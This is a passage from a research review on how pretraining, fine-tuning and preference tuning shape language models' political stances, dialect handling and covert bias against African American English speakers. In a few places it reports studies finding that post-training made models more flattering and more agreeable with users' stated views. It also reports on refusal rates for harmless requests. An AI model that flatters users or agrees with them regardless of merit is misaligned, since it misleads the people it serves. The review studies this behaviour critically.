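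Ryan and colleagues kept the games in which the human partner had found the secret word, and cut each transcript just before the right guess. Most of the dialect gap, which reached 17.1 points, appeared during supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Mistral into OpenChat, the starting point for Starling, raised accuracy by 36.3 points on American games, 27.9 on Nigerian ones and 20.3 on Indian ones. Preference tuning significantly improved Zephyr's American score but had no significant effect on Starling.

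The base models could hardly play the game, though. Llama 2 found about 5% of the words and Mistral about 8%, and a model that nearly always fails will fail about equally on everyone's transcripts. Indian games may already have been harder for Mistral, and fine-tuning may only have made the difference visible. The three groups also held different conversations, so their transcripts aren't paired. Fine-tuning improved performance most on American English, which matters to an Indian user whatever the cause, but the comparison can't show that fine-tuning created the weakness on Indian English.

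A test of Quebec French suggests that knowledge of a dialect comes mostly from pretraining. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested 21 models on regional idioms, using fairly simple instructions, before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions scored only 2.3% higher on average.

Ryan and colleagues also tested the assistants in nine languages. In reading comprehension, the assistants improved in most languages and got significantly worse in none, even though their developers had mainly intended them for English. In a second test, which required copying an answer out of a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

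The example answers probably explain the difference. 13.1% of Tülu's example answers were in languages other than English, though its developers hadn't intended this. Most of these came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Zephyr's example answers were 99.9% English. All four assistants lost some accuracy in Bengali, which was almost absent from Tülu's data. A modest amount of multilingual text in supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved performance in many languages, regardless of who judged the answers afterwards.

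The comparison of opinions used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. On a 100-point scale of similarity, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Llama 2 was already slightly closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and in Llama 2 Chat those gaps grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The other assistants shifted in the same direction. Agreement with German and Australian opinion changed about as much as agreement with American opinion.

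These shifts are small and occurred with both human and GPT-4 feedback. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so outsiders can't tell whether its human annotators or its example answers caused its shift.

### When a model acquires its stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided the problem of missing checkpoints by training the models themselves. They started from four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies every 100 or 500 steps. Each copy answered 550 questions that the researchers had adapted from PRISM. The questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classed every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

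Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early in training, sometimes by a lot. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer immigration questions neutrally, and nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, its share of neutral answers hardly changed, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets, though their makers meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

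Bhatia and colleagues then did preference tuning on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's early data. They used PPO (the standard algorithm for RLHF), DPO, and SimPO (a method similar to DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version). The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of supportive answers after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
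| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The paper describes the effect of preference tuning as "minimal to no value drift", which understates some of these changes. SimPO's 27-point shift on climate change is larger than Alpaca's 15-point increase in support for immigration. Still, most of the changes are modest, and all are well below the 38-point shift from WildChat.

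Their explanation is that the two answers in a standard preference pair usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers about immigration are neutral, an annotator can't express a preference for or against immigration by choosing between them. To test this, the researchers had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one set of models with the supportive answers marked as preferred and another with the opposing answers marked as preferred.

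The results depended on the training method. With PPO, support for immigration changed by no more than 2 points, whether the preference data favored supportive or opposing answers, because the penalty for drifting from the starting model limited the change. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes. DPO raised support by 53 points when the data favored supportive answers. When the data favored opposing answers, DPO shifted the model only partway toward opposition, which didn't become its usual stance. SimPO raised support by 15 points. Preference data can therefore change a model's stances, but only if the paired answers differ in stance and the training method allows the change.

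Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured what pretraining had contributed, which Bhatia and colleagues didn't try to do. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* examines Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data and checkpoints. On eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment, the model leaned the same way after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. Later training mostly changed how strongly it leaned.

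The model's stances also closely matched those in its training documents, with correlations of about 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after DPO. But each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the data for every stage leaned in the same direction, so the model would look much the same whichever stage had the most influence.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

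A reward model also starts out as a language model, so training on annotators' choices adds to preferences it already has. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. They had each model score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

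Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. They used words that psychologists had sorted into "agency", such as "success" and "skills", and "communion", such as "friends" and "relationships". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

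The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. On a second dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs offset most of the difference, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many pairs.

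Training on the same preference data made the two models more alike, so the annotators' preferences did have an effect. But two developers who hired the same annotators could still end up with different reward models. A few thousand comparisons from AAE speakers might leave most of a base model's preferences unchanged, even if every comparison were excellent.

One-word answers to an odd question are a narrow test of values, and Christian and colleagues didn't train assistants with their reward models. The Starling reward model's ranking of countries hardly showed up in the assistant trained with it, so a preference for "Freedom" might not carry over either. Meta or Google had also already instruction-tuned each starting model, so the reward models could have picked up some preferences from those companies' annotators as well as from pretraining.

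### Attitudes towards speakers of African American English

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether preference tuning changes a model's bias about people who speak AAE. The researchers measured covert bias with a method from Hofmann and colleagues, which compares how readily a model associates a trait such as "brilliant" with the writer of an AAE tweet and with the writer of an SAE tweet. They measured overt bias by naming the person's race instead.

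One study trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data using DPO, ORPO (which needs neither a reward model nor a reference copy of the starting model) and RLOO (a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model). Before training, the model linked both the most flattering and the least flattering traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. None of the three methods changed this covert pattern much, and neither changing the preference dataset nor training for three times as long removed it. Overt bias changed more, though not reliably for the better.

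Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the associations harder to shift. When Barnhart and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base model, the odds of a trait following the AAE version of a tweet, relative to the SAE version, rose by about 19% on average, compared with about 5% when supervised fine-tuning came first. (These percentages are converted from the paper's average log ratios.) Neither increase is in itself an improvement, because the average includes both flattering and unflattering traits.

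The researchers also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of Anthropic's preference examples into AAE, in case the model needed more exposure to the dialect. The general pattern again remained. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training, came closest to treating flattering and unflattering traits alike, but it linked the great majority of them more strongly with SAE speakers.

This is decent evidence that ordinary preference data leaves covert bias unchanged, but weaker evidence about what annotators could achieve. Anthropic's workers were comparing answers for helpfulness and harm, so few of their comparisons can have rewarded or penalized an assumption about somebody's dialect. Translating those comparisons into AAE changed the language of the examples but kept the original workers' verdicts. Barnhart and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters because they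 lacked computing power, and full training might have changed the model more.

### Behaviour that changes more during preference tuning

Other behaviour does shift at the preference stage. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a user message saying that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, cut off just before the result. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails equal odds, but many finished assistants give higher odds to whichever result leads to the harmless task. In the instruction-following version of OLMo 3.1 32B, this preference was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared at the DPO stage.

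A reasoning version of the OLMo model went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring the tilt. Its preference pairs contrasted the work of stronger and weaker reasoners, whereas the other version's pairs contrasted chat answers. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the content of the pairs matters more than preference tuning itself. But predicting a user's coin flip is very different from refusing a request, and other evidence suggests that refusal behaviour comes mainly from the earlier stages. A team at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions. Both sets refused harmless requests and answered harmful ones at very similar rates. The team warns against assuming the same of other companies' models.

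Flattery is another candidate. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that models agreed more with a user's stated view after post-training in all four open training pipelines it examined. The sharpest rise came at DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of stating a view grew from 19 to 42 points. Agreeableness is more a manner of responding than a position on an issue, and the two answers in an ordinary preference pair may well differ in it.

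The same should be true of the form of language. If preference pairs differ mainly in style, annotators who like polished standard prose have many chances to reward it, even where they have none to express a view on immigration. But earlier training stages also push models toward standard language. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted American and British variants, such as "color" and "colour", in public training data. American forms made up about 76% of the matches in the main group of fine-tuning datasets and 80% in the main group of preference datasets. American spellings already accounted for 73 to 87% in the six pretraining collections, which models learn from long before annotators compare their answers.

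When developers deliberately teach a model to write in regional varieties of English, supervised fine-tuning again produces most of the change. *DiaLLM* (2026) measured the density of dialect features in a Llama model's answers. On a rough conversion of its logarithmic scores, supervised fine-tuning raised the figure from 9 to 17 features, and none of three later methods brought it above 18.

What a model learns late in training may also carry over less well to unfamiliar wording. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked four checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They then put each question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The base model had a favourite answer that held up under this rewording for 9.8% of the questions, and the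 finished model had one for 12.6%. The share of questions with a favourite that did not hold up rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

Most of the preferences that post-training added depended on how the question was phrased. This finding may not extend to values or dialects, because the questions asked about butterflies in new settings. But if manners follow the same pattern, a warm reply that a model learned from SAE questions would be less dependable in AAE than a habit from pretraining.

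### Annotators' influence through example answers

These comparisons suggest that preference annotators don't decide a model's values by themselves. On political stances, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning usually matter more, and pretraining has often set the direction already. But annotators can still matter when the preference stage changes little, because many example answers come from models that annotators had already shaped. WildChat's neutral answers about immigration, for example, came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A checkpoint comparison would attribute that neutrality to supervised fine-tuning, even if OpenAI's annotators had first rewarded it.

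Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama models to give the majority survey answers of a particular demographic group, such as Democrats or Republicans. These models then answered 5,000 questions from tests of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, and the researchers trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models leaned towards the opinions of the model that had produced their training data, although the training examples contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who fine-tunes a model on the outputs of another company's model may therefore also give it some of the preferences of that company's annotators.

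Liu and colleagues also varied the mix of opinions in the training data. When the questions resembled those in training, all five of their training sequences, including supervised fine-tuning alone, exaggerated whichever side was in the majority. The exaggeration that theorists predict for preference tuning can therefore also occur without it. Having the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

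The stages differed most when the researchers tried to undo a political slant. They started with 11 versions of Llama, whose answers ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of Republican and Democratic answers brought every version close to neutral. DPO on an even mixture left them near where they had started, and the most slanted versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers. The experiment tested multiple-choice survey opinions, which are simpler than the manner of a reply. But if manner responds similarly, recruiting a balanced group of annotators for the last stage of training may be too late, and developers may also need to change the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

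## Training experiments that change whose feedback is used

Researchers can train copies of one model on different groups' judgements, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. This can show what would have happened if other people had judged the model's answers, whereas comparing checkpoints shows only when a model changes.

### A separate model for each group of raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied whose feedback was used in training, drawing on 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each participant read five answers from a chatbot without safety training and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the questions concerned gender. In one exchange, a user asks why Australian women are "so aggressive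 and stupid", and the chatbot blames their education. To get varied answers, the researchers told the chatbot to write some as an empathetic person and others as a believer in patriarchy.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. The paper presents these figures as percentage differences in the ratings, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. If half of the White participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that about 59% of the Black participants did. The German participants, who read translations, did not differ significantly from the Americans on any of the five qualities.

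The researchers then trained seven models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared, and had GPT-4o-mini score the new answers. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 4.9 percentage points on average, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6 points. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity scores by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by 8.3 points and cut toxicity by 0.242. The choice of raters therefore affected emotional awareness considerably but toxicity only slightly.

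Black raters and conservative raters had each found *more* of the original answers emotionally aware, so they may have a different idea of what counts. These results therefore don't show that their feedback teaches models to be less caring. GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by one standard, so a model that had learned Black raters' standard perfectly could still score lower. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but members of the groups did not rate the models trained on their feedback.

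Some of the gap may also come from sampling. Each person rated answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, so the 138 Black participants' roughly 690 ratings of emotional awareness probably covered mostly different answers from an equal number of White participants' ratings. The result held across the seven models, but if all seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings, it could still come partly from which answers each set covered. Training models on ratings from two random samples of White participants would show how large a gap arises by chance.

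Raters also disagreed within every group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on "Black feedback" therefore learns a mixture of views. The experiment also does not measure an effect of dialect, because the survey recorded ethnicity, country, age, gender and politics but not which variety of English or German people spoke.

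### How raters record their opinions

Several technical choices changed the models' toxicity more than the raters' gender did:

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 0.139 |

Ali and colleagues conclude from the third comparison that disagreement between raters contains useful information and keeping it makes models safer. Their other results suggest a more ordinary explanation. Each answer had only about three ratings, so many majority votes must have been ties, which the researchers broke at random. Majority voting cut toxicity by 0.158, hardly more than the 0.146 from using a single rater's score. Keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many examples.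 Averaging the ratings for each answer, which removes the disagreement but uses everyone's opinion, did almost as well as keeping them all (0.229 against 0.242).

Training only on unanimous ratings cut toxicity by just 0.039. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so this rule left only around 260 answers for training. A developer who discards contested examples to clean a dataset may therefore lose most of it. Averaging has an advantage for minorities over majority voting, because one dissenter's extreme score still changes the average but doesn't affect the majority vote. But lower toxicity doesn't show that the dissenters would prefer the resulting model.

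### Giving raters something to choose between

Changing the raters has little effect if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the Community Alignment dataset, tested this by using a version of GPT-4o as an artificial rater. They told it to prefer the answer that better fitted given values, such as traditional or secular ones. The questions came from PRISM, and there were three sets of answers. A Llama model wrote the first set in the usual way, with each answer generated independently. The second set was PRISM's own answers from 21 models. For the third, Llama generated deliberately varied answers together, as it did for Community Alignment.

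Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets matched the chosen value better than the original model about half the time, as would be expected by chance. Models fine-tuned on the third set did so about 70 to 90% of the time. With the usual sampling method, 15% of groups of four answers included at least one traditional answer, compared with 60% when the model generated deliberately varied answers.

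The same judge chose the training answers and graded the final models. Its labels had matched human labels in 86% of cases for traditional versus secular values and 78% for security versus self-expression. The experiment therefore tests whether training can pass a strong, consistent preference on to a model. It does not show what a model would learn from Brazilian or Indian annotators.

### Training on everyone, or on one person at a time

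Group averages fit many of a group's members badly, so another approach is to adapt the model to each person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back two years after they had given their ratings, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without further training.
- The same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings.
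- A personal version, trained on the same ratings but with information about who gave them.
- A Llama model whose instructions described the participant.

The personal version places ten learned vectors before the user's question, where they work somewhat like an introductory note. Each person's vectors are a different mixture of shared components, so the model can learn something about a person from few ratings by drawing on people with similar tastes. An unknown user gets a generic set of vectors.

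For opening answers, participants chose the personal version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the version with a written description 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the personal version 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled version 4.3 points higher, so personal training added only about 1.5 points more than pooled training.

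This is a better test than most because the people who supplied the feedback also judged the result. But it can't show that a diverse pool of raters is better than a uniform one. Kirk and colleagues did not train a version on the same number of ratings from a uniform pool, such as Americans only, so the 4.3 points may come from extra training of any kind. Both fine-tuned versions also wrote longer answers. Length accounted for much of the pooled version's advantage, but the personal version kept a significant lead over the original after an adjustment for length.

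The small gap between personal and pooled training may also reflect what participants asked the chatbots about. A pooled model can learn that people who ask about scripture tend to like different sorts of answers from people who ask about tax, even without data on who is asking. Because PRISM recruited only fluent English speakers, the experiment may also understate how much personal training could help people whose language is further from the standard.

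### Small groups, stereotypes and bad habits

The simplest way to give a small group more influence is to give its judgements more weight. Suppose 100 AAE speakers and 900 other people each judge one pair of answers, and the developer counts each AAE speaker's choice nine times. The two groups then have equal influence, but the developer has learned nothing more about AAE speakers. If 60 of the 100 preferred the blunt reply, the true share of AAE speakers who prefer it could still be between about 50% and 70%. And if each answer gets one score for everybody, weighting may only change which side loses, as the arithmetic of pooled preferences showed.

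Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, compared ways to weight demographic groups in a related task, predicting how a country's people would answer survey questions. Their method uses a language model to simulate several people within each group and predict their answers, without training on any group's feedback. Weighting all groups equally worked better overall than weighting them by population, but reduced the error by at most about 3%. The method can cover a group that nobody has surveyed, but the simulated people will reflect any errors in the model's picture of that group.

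Developers can also train a separate model, or a small add-on, for each group. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) examines *OpinionGPT*, which has eleven add-ons, each trained on text written by members of one group, such as Germans, conservatives or people over 30, rather than on which answers they preferred. Every new group needs its own data, and dividing a group leaves less data for each part. A model for older Black women in the rural South would learn from very few people and might reflect their individual preferences rather than those the group shares.

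Group labels can also be poor predictors of what an individual thinks. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to predict people's ratings from a text and a description of the rater. It did better than models given only the text, but the demographic details didn't help. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond strongly to a label while exaggerating differences that people don't show. They recommend using demographic categories to check whom a model serves, rather than to assume that a group has one viewpoint.

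Personalized training avoids group labels but needs data from each user. The returning PRISM participants preferred to provide that data deliberately. They gave methods based on ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from information such as demographics or chat history. A chatbot that guessed a user's dialect and switched style would be inferring preferences in this way.

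People's preferences can also be bad for them. Fine-tuning on PRISM made the models half a point more flattering on a ten-point scale and about 0.6 points more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits even when response length was held constant. Training a model more faithfully on one person's preferences would presumably reinforce these traits, along with insults about women if that person enjoys them. Developers could limit the damage by letting feedback change tone and wording while keeping the same rules on dangerous requests for everyone.

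Cost is a weaker objection to experiments than to finished products. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total. Serving a separate model to each community costs more because the developer has to maintain every version and work out which one a user needs. *DiaLLM* does not solve the problem of matching users to its regional versions.

### Adding dialect to the preference data

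The closest experiment on dialect changes the language of the answers rather than the people judging them. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, first used detectors to look for dialect in two open preference datasets and found it in 0.81% of the prompts in one and 0.64% in the other. They then repeated the DPO stage of a small OLMo model's training with extra preference pairs. In each extra pair, the preferred reply was a standard reply that a program had rewritten into AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

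The researchers measured how far the model's replies shifted towards the user's variety. A score of 0 means dialect and standard requests get equally standard replies, and 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do. To test whether the model had generalized beyond the added examples, they counted only dialect features that the added pairs didn't contain. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect, although 20,000 was 14% of the training data. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the score rose by 0.043 on average.

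That small gain had side effects. The model also began using dialect features with users who wrote in standard English, and in one run its replies to Singlish users contained over nine times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages. The researchers therefore built pairs that also penalised exaggerated dialect and dialect in replies to standard requests. Training on these pairs raised the score by 0.173 without detectably adding dialect to replies to standard-English users. But the model still used some dialect when a user explicitly asked for Standard English, and the gain on a larger Qwen model was only 0.017.

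Preference data can change the variety in which a model answers, but a small amount of dialect data may have no effect. A developer who adds comparisons from a few AAE speakers to a huge standard-English dataset might see no change, and might wrongly conclude that AAE speakers' preferences don't matter. The experiment doesn't show what AAE speakers prefer, because a program labeled the dialect reply as better. Kou and colleagues say that speakers should decide whether a model answers in their variety.

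Automatic scores for dialect can also differ from speakers' judgments. *DiaLLM* compared three training methods for Australian, Indian and Northern British English, two of which used a score based partly on the number of dialect features in an answer. GRPO, one of the three methods, produced the highest density of features, but people familiar with the varieties judged its answers the least dialectal in a direct comparison. Only two people judged each variety, and they often disagreed, but the result is a reason not to replace speakers' judgments with a count of features.

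### The missing dialect experiment

No published study appears to have compared a model trained on standard speakers' judgements with an otherwise identical model trained on vernacular speakers' judgements. Mire and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to answers in African American English (AAE), but without such a comparison, it is unknown how much this gap would shrink if AAE speakers supplied the feedback.

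An American version could recruit three groups of similar age and education: people who grew up speaking AAE, Black Americans who didn't, and White speakers of SAE. Comparing the first two would help separate the effect of dialect from that of race. All participants would need to pass a short AAE comprehension test, so that misreadings aren't mistaken for differences in preference.

AAE speakers would write half of the questions and the AAE versions of the answers, because conversion programs can garble the text. A message such as "I be freezing up every time I present" would get four replies, a warm one and a blunt one in both AAE and SAE. All three groups would judge the same pairs, and some people would judge the same pair twice to show how much of the disagreement is noise. The researchers would then train copies of one model on each group's choices, and on those of two random halves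 of each group, to check whether the models differ more between groups than within them.

Each of the three worries about standard-language annotators predicts a different result:

| If the problem is | The models should show |
|---|---|
| Values | Different choices between warm and blunt replies, even when both are in SAE |
| Form | Different choices between AAE and SAE versions of the same reply |
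| Carry-over | Better answers to AAE questions after training on such questions, whichever group judged |

AAE speakers might also judge by the standard they learned at school. To detect this, the researchers could ask half of each group which reply is better and the other half which reply they would rather receive. If the groups differ only on the second question, rewriting the instructions would matter more than recruiting new annotators.

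Speakers from all three groups should then rate the finished models without knowing which is which. Simulated users would be a poor substitute. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant and held its own conversations with the four chatbots, but it picked that person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 5 points that Ali and colleagues found, the researchers would need about 1,600 rated answers from each model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions. The training data would also be affordable. If each group judged 5,000 pairs at one to ten dollars a judgement, the total would be between $15,000 and $150,000.

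## Ordinary requests in dialect: answers, judgements and refusals

No one has yet run the training experiment on dialect, but researchers have tested how finished models respond to harmless requests written in dialect. The tests cover the models' assumptions about the writer, the quality of their answers and how often they refuse. Such tests can detect unequal treatment but seldom identify its cause, and several do not separate dialect from other features, such as swearing, spelling mistakes or a sentence in which the user states their race.

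### Guessing what a writer is like

Much of this work borrows a method from sociolinguistics called the matched-guise technique. People hear recordings in two languages or dialects and say what they think of the speakers. In the classic version, one bilingual person secretly makes both recordings, so any difference in the listeners' opinions must come from the language.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets. They gave a model a tweet in either AAE, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or SAE, and measured how likely the model was to describe the writer with each of a list of adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

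The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among Americans' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' answers were much more positive when the researchers asked about African Americans by name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked African Americans most strongly with positive adjectives only, but AAE with negative ones only.

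The models' decisions followed the same pattern. When asked to match writers to 84 occupations, they were less likely to link AAE writers with any job. The jobs they linked least with AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, need a degree, while those they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials, the models were more likely to convict defendants whose statements were in AAE, and more likely to sentence them to death for murder. Nobody sentences people this way, so the trials are better evidence of a model's associations than of harm to users. The job results are closer to real life, because some employers already use software to analyse applicants' social media posts.

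Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widened the gap between open and hidden prejudice, because it improved what models say about African Americans but didn't change what they associate with AAE. Comparing commercial models can't fully isolate the effect of feedback, because they also differ in many other ways. But when Barnhart and colleagues tuned a single Llama model on preference data, its hidden associations also hardly changed.

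The paired tweets are a weakness in this evidence. Online workers rewrote AAE tweets in SAE, with instructions to spell out abbreviations like "lol", correct the punctuation and delete emoticons. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* points out that the two versions therefore differ in formality as well as dialect. Workers also removed swearwords they were supposed to keep, and in over 10% of pairs the AAE tweet contains more swearing. A model that calls the writer of an AAE tweet rude may be reacting to the swearing.

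Hofmann and colleagues partly address this by testing eight features of AAE one at a time, including the habitual "be" and the missing "is". Each feature triggered the stereotypes. The results for Appalachian English and for text with random errors could not explain the pattern. So the prejudice is probably real, but the tweet pairs may exaggerate it.

### Judging two tweets side by side

Those models are all old now, so *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* repeated the test on three somewhat newer ones: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5.

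When the models rated tweets one at a time, they gave the AAE versions lower scores for good traits and higher scores for bad ones. The gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for being articulate and close to zero for determination. Showing the two versions side by side increased DeepSeek-V3's gaps by about half on average, and 11 of the 12 then exceeded 0.5. The other two models' gaps mostly grew too, though the effect was less consistent in other versions of Llama. This is worrying for AI feedback, because a model that labels preference data usually compares two answers directly.

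Telling the models which tweet was in AAE further widened the gaps in side-by-side comparisons for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. The researchers present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who got kinder answers when they named the group. I don't think the results conflict, because the label served a different purpose in each study.

Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, while the newer study attached the label to a tweet the model was already rating.

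The newer study used the same tweet pairs, but models rated the tweets rather than their writers, which makes the formality problem worse. A tweet that a worker has rewritten with full punctuation and no slang is more articulate in the ordinary sense, whatever its dialect. The largest gaps were for "articulate", "incoherent" and "unsophisticated", as one would expect if polish explained part of the result.

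The researchers tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning Llama to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. In side-by-side ratings, the gap then shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight. *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, a preliminary study by Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025), tested how three models label the sentiment of texts. All three tended to class AAE as negative more often than SAE, and the tendency was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B.

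### Shopping questions without "is"

Most people who write to a chatbot want an answer, not a judgement of their character, so the audit framework in the paper that criticised the tweet pairs tests whether a chatbot's answers are correct. The researchers tried it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or examples. They used rules to convert the questions into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, then made every version sloppier in steps by removing capitals, removing punctuation and adding typos. They typed the resulting 720 prompts into Amazon's app by hand.

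Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to questions in SAE. The auditors report no such difference for Appalachian or Chicano English, but their program had left many of the Chicano English questions unchanged.

Much of the trouble came from leaving out the word "is". When asked "Is this jacket machine washable?" on the jacket's page, Rufus found the care instructions, but when asked "This jacket machine washable?", it tended to ignore the page and search for other jackets. It failed in this way on 25 of 36 questions without "is" (69%). On otherwise identical questions with "is", it was wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%).

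The counts are consistent with only six original questions in 24 versions each, so the percentages might be quite different for other products, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Shoppers often type searches like "jacket machine washable", and the model may be treating a question without "is" as one of these searches. If so, training examples that leave out "is" might fix the problem, as the auditors suggest.

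### Reasoning problems in AAE

Elle gave eight models 1,200 reasoning problems in SAE and AAE. All eight scored lower in AAE, whether or not they reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, the drop ranged from 1.5 percentage points for a small Qwen model to 5.7 for a small Llama model. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies, fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, which means it gave about a third more wrong answers in AAE.

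Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain why AAE is hard for models. Elle made the SAE problems look unfamiliar by damaging them at random, for example by deleting 15% of the characters, and tested nine smaller models on them. AAE lowered these models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while no type of random damage lowered it by more than 1.2 points, and neither did translating the problems into other languages. Text with 15% of its characters missing was harder for models to predict than AAE, but it lowered their accuracy less.

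The way models split words into pieces doesn't explain the gap either. A model may treat "building" as one piece and "buildin'" as three. But when Elle made the nine models process all text character by character, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

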